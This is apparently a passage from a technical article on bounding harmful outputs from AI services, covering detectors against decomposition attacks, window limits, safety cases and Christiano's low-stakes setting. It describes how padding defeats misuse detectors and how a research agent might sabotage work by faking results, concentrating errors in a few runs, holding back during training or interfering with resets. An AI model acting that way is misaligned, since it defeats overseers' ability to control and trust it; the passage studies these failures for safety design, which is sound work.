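Their simplest defence with memory examined a user's most recent requests, up to about 100. This worked when half the requests were part of an attack, but padding the attack with unrelated requests defeated it, just as it defeats a window limit. A second design kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from the user's whole history and had a model judge them together. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. Padding still caused many more false alarms.

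An AUC of 0.86 is not enough to block users automatically. If the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, a provider willing to block 1% of harmless users would catch about 21% of harmful ones. If one user in 1,000 is harmful, applying this threshold to 100,000 users would block 21 harmful users and 999 harmless ones. Separating attackers from ordinary customers may be easier than in this test, where the harmless requests also came from questions about hazardous subjects. On the other hand, the trained detector's training data included examples of the same attack used in the test.

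Memory helps much less if the provider can't tell which accounts belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who can use accounts that the service can't link and can retry after a refusal. They prove that no defence based only on the requests it sees can reliably stop these attackers while refusing few harmless requests for the same information. They conclude that an effective defence needs something more, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones or control over how people use the answers.

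## Setting the window and the limit in a safety argument

The limit of 5 harmful outputs in 1,000 requests was only a convenient example and isn't based on a real service. In a safety argument, both numbers need a justification. The window w can be based on how long the operator takes to notice and repair a failure, and the limit k on how many harmful outputs people can tolerate during that time.

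### From response time to a limit

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and the operator needs two hours to notice a failure, find its cause and install a fix. About 83,000 requests arrive in that time, so the window w is 83,000 requests. If a harmful output costs at most $2,000 to put right and the company can absorb $10,000 per incident, the limit k is 5 harmful outputs. The tolerable rate k/w is then about 6 harmful outputs per 100,000 requests.

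This rate makes no allowance for harmful outputs clustering by chance. If requests are independent, windows average five harmful outputs, and 38% of them contain six or more. To keep every window within the limit for a whole year with 95% probability, the bound by first harmful output requires a p of about 4 in a million, a fourteenth of the tolerable rate. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 710,000 tests with no harmful outputs. If the operator can establish only that p is at most 1 in 10,000, the smallest limit that the same bound supports is 26, and the company has to decide whether it can absorb $52,000.

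The window must cover all requests from the first harmful output until the repair is finished, including those before the alarm. If a failure goes unnoticed for a day before the two-hour repair begins, w is about 1.1 million. The company must also be able to tolerate k harmful outputs in every window. Five every two hours is almost 22,000 a year.

With a budget controller, w also determines when service resumes, which here is about two hours after the first harmful output. If the repair takes three hours, the controller will release more harmful outputs before the fault is fixed.

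*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) makes response time an explicit premise. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within one month, which would make w about 30 million requests on the example service.

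To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak suddenly appearing that defeats every safeguard. In their simulation, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable threshold, because a novice needs weeks or months of work to cause the harm. They stress that the month is an arbitrary placeholder and that the model's inputs are highly uncertain. They also leave open how to handle threats that unfold faster than a developer can respond. The argument then depends on k, because the harm will be done before any repair.

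### When average behaviour is enough

In some settings, the operator may not need a window limit at all. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use the idea of a low-stakes setting, which Paul Christiano defined in 2021. In such a setting, no small number of decisions can do much damage. The definition uses two quantities:

- ρ is the most that a single decision can change the value of the outcome.
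- r is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before retraining on new data takes effect. (Christiano calls it k.)

A setting is low-stakes if ρ × r, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If retraining also takes two hours in the example, ρ × r is $2,000 × 83,000, or about $167 million, which few companies would consider small.

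Christiano first scores each decision by how well things would go if the system made it and then behaved ideally from then on. The loss from a decision is the gap between its score and the ideal decision's score, and is at most ρ. These losses add up to the total shortfall because the intermediate scores cancel.

The operator keeps collecting data and retraining. When users start sending a new kind of request, the system may handle it badly, but only until it has trained on examples. The developer therefore doesn't have to anticipate every situation. Christiano's goal is a total shortfall, or regret, of order

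ρr√T

after T decisions. Per decision this is ρr/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. A burst of bad decisions costs at most about ρr before retraining corrects it, so if ρr is small, good average behaviour is sufficient.

The proof requires a convex training problem, roughly one with no false optima. Training a neural network isn't convex, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect a similar result there. The bound can also take a long time to become useful. If its unstated constant is 1, it is lower than the worst possible loss, ρT, only when T is greater than r². At a million requests a day, that takes 19 years (6.9 billion requests) if the latency r is 83,000 requests, and one day if r is 1,000.

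A window limit can make a setting low-stakes. If w equals r and no window contains more than k harmful outputs, the maximum possible damage before retraining falls from ρr to ρk, or from $167 million to $10,000 in the example.

In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, one commenter thought that assuming the AI is trying to achieve the goal its developers intended might isolate the problem just as cleanly. Christiano replied that this assumption is hard to define, because several versions of a goal can fit the training examples but differ in a new situation. The commenter came to agree that an assumption about the environment is harder to exploit unfairly than one about the AI.

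The commenter also objected that assuming low stakes ignores the danger of an AI tampering with its own training. Christiano considered the assumption plausible for some real problems, in which the training process is protected. He conceded that the stakes can depend partly on the training method, so a developer could still cheat, but argued that a method that creates high stakes has to handle them itself. Similarly, an operator who connects a model to a payment system raises ρ and has to lower k to match.

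Christiano's low-stakes setting excludes the sudden, irreversible failures that many people fear most, which he treats as a separate problem. But he thinks low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. Even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of small steps, the situation could deteriorate because people didn't understand the steps. A window limit has the same weakness, since harmless-looking answers can add up to harm.

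### An error rate held down by retraining

Buhl and colleagues apply the low-stakes idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It spends about 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks, and returns a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

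To make the agent honest, the developers train it through debate. One model argues for an answer, another looks for flaws, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play this well make mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level, ε.
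4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind. A major gap is that nobody knows how to ensure a model isn't holding back its best moves during training.

For the fourth claim, they assume the agent uses each error to do as much damage as possible. They then argue that sabotage requires at least Z bad actions in one run, and that an agent with error rate ε can't take that many. They call this last step straightforward because the developer can calculate the expected number of bad actions from ε and the number of actions in a run.

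An expected number is not enough, however. The following analysis is not from Buhl and colleagues, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 50. The expected number of bad actions is 10, but whether 50 can occur depends on what ε limits:

- If at most 0.1% of the actions in every run are bad, no run has more than 10, and sabotage is impossible. This is a window limit with w = 10,000 and k = 10, applied to whole runs.
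- If each action has at most a 0.1% chance of being bad, whatever happened before, the chance of 50 or more in a run is below 1 in 10^18.
- If 0.1% is an average over many runs, 100 runs can include 1,000 bad actions. The agent could take 50 in each of 20 runs and sabotage a fifth of the research.

Online training mainly controls the average, so the fourth claim needs extra evidence for one of the two stronger conditions. Buhl and colleagues suggest using a probability distribution for ε instead of a single value. This would help if the distribution allowed for some runs being much worse than others, because an agent that aims to do damage has good reason to concentrate its errors in a few runs.

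Retraining more often doesn't solve the problem. If the developers retrain after every 40 actions, the agent can't take 50 bad ones before the next retraining. But retraining corrects only the errors the judge catches, and Buhl and colleagues are mainly worried about an agent that misbehaves where the judge can't catch it. Those errors can continue after every update, and a budget controller wouldn't count them either. The limit has to come from a bound on the conditional probability of a real error, whether or not the judge catches it. Buhl and colleagues' regret formula accounts for errors that remain after training with the term ρε′T, which grows in proportion to T.

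The runs must also be isolated from each other. If the agent can continue its sabotage from one run to the next, five runs with 10 bad actions each are enough to reach Z. Buhl and colleagues rely on resets to prevent this. They note, however, that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

In the online discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a commenter worried that debates could present human judges with unfamiliar kinds of questions that they judge unreliably. Suggested solutions included keeping the questions in deployment similar to those in training while continuing to retrain the simulated judges, and using a debate procedure that reports uncertainty when the questions become too unfamiliar. Unfamiliar questions are another possible blind spot of the judge, and they matter for a window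 limit because several can arrive in the same window.

### When some outputs are worse than others

Buhl and colleagues' argument fails if a single bad action is enough (Z = 1). The window limit then has to be k = 0, and the length of the window no longer matters, because a stream with no harmful output in any window has none at all. The budget controller is useless in this case because it starts with no budget and refuses every request.

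The remaining options are to check every output before release or to show that catastrophes are extremely improbable. If a service handles a million requests a day, the probability p of a catastrophe per request must be at most about 1 in 7 billion for the service to have a 95% chance of going a year without one. Showing this by testing would take about 21 billion trials without a catastrophe.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) explains why the usual guarantees for learning systems don't cover this case. These guarantees ensure that the average loss per step approaches zero as the number of steps, T, grows, but the total number of serious mistakes can still grow without limit. For example, an average chance of catastrophe of 1/√T per step approaches zero as T grows. But over a million steps it is 1 in 1,000 per step, which makes a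 catastrophe practically certain.

Plaut and colleagues multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the chance of avoiding it altogether. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and the goal is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor would. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks for help at a rate approaching zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

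The result is better if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn. If an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, then over a long enough run an agent can get as close to the mentor's level of safety as desired, while asking for help in a shrinking share of cases. A language model could do something similar by passing unfamiliar requests to a person, but nobody has shown that the requests people send to a general-purpose model meet these conditions.

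Irreversible harm can build up gradually as well as come from a single disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also considers a goal that sums the damage from all steps, the "total amount of irreversible damage". If each harmful output does a little permanent damage, the operator needs a limit on the total, because a window limit doesn't count damage from before the window.

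If harmful outputs vary in severity, the operator can score each one by severity and limit the total score per window. Suppose a minor harm scores 1, a serious one scores 20, and the limit is 100. The next output might be serious, so the controller has to stop once the total exceeds 80, even if all the harm so far was minor. Alternatively, the operator can set separate limits, such as 50 minor and 5 serious harmful outputs. Once either limit is reached, the controller needs a filter to recognise requests that can't cause that kind of harm, and it can answer only those.

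### Counting requests or counting hours

The two-hour response time corresponds to 83,000 requests only if traffic is steady. The table compares a limit of five harmful outputs in any 83,000 requests with a limit of five in any two hours.

| Traffic | Time for 83,000 requests | Harmful outputs the request limit allows in two hours | Average share of harmful outputs the two-hour limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
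| Normal | 2 hours | 5 | 6 in 100,000 |
| Ten times normal | 12 minutes | 50 | 6 in 1 million |
| A tenth of normal | 20 hours | 5 | 6 in 10,000 |

During a surge, the request limit permits ten times as much harm before the operator can respond. When traffic is low, the same limit can make the budget controller refuse requests for most of a day after the fifth harmful output. The two-hour limit avoids both problems, but during a surge the model must be ten times safer per request to stay within it. Otherwise, the controller will refuse more requests when demand is highest.

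Engineers make a similar distinction for systems that protect people from dangerous machinery. According to Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, the international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that detect a hazardous situation and restore a safe state. The standard calls an event that requires such a response a demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain that the standard measures reliability in two ways:

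- For systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, it uses the average probability of failure on demand.
- For systems that act often or all the time, such as railway signalling, it uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

The dividing line is one demand per year, where the two measures roughly agree. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, lists the limits for the standard's four safety levels. At the second level, a system must fail in fewer than 1 in 100 demands, or less than once in a million hours. With one demand per year, failing in 1 in 100 demands means failing about once in 100 years, or 876,000 hours.

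A model with a million users a day is well beyond this line if every request could produce harm. The strictest level for rarely used systems allows a failure probability of just under 1 in 10,000 per demand, which would mean about 100 harmful outputs a day at a million daily requests. An hourly limit makes the amount of harm visible, whereas a failure rate per request can look excellent even when a lot of harm occurs.

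Measuring failures per demand makes more sense for a safeguard against rare requests, such as a filter that stops people from getting help with a biological weapon. The expected number of dangerous events per year is the probability of failure on demand multiplied by the number of demands per year. Such a filter can be broken before anyone notices, so regular tests matter. If it breaks once a year, and the operator tests it every 24 hours and repairs it immediately, it is broken for an average of 12 hours a year, or 0.14% of the time. With 100 dangerous requests a year, the expected number of failures is 0.14.

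This calculation assumes that demands arrive regardless of whether the filter works. That is a reasonable assumption for fires and sprinklers, but an attacker can keep testing a filter and tell others when it breaks. All 100 requests could then arrive during the same 12 hours. A low average probability of failure on demand doesn't prevent this, so the operator still needs a limit on the number of harmful outputs before the filter is repaired.

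A window measured in hours also makes padding with harmless requests less effective, because the user has to wait two hours for the budget to refill. A single account can still get five harmful outputs every two hours, but automation can't speed this up.

If the operator has to count requests, setting w to the number expected in two hours at peak traffic gives the same protection as counting hours. To cover surges of up to ten times normal traffic, the limit would be five harmful outputs in about 830,000 consecutive requests. As long as traffic stays below that peak, no two-hour period can contain more than five harmful outputs. The drawback is that at normal traffic, a harmful output counts against the limit for 20 hours instead of two.
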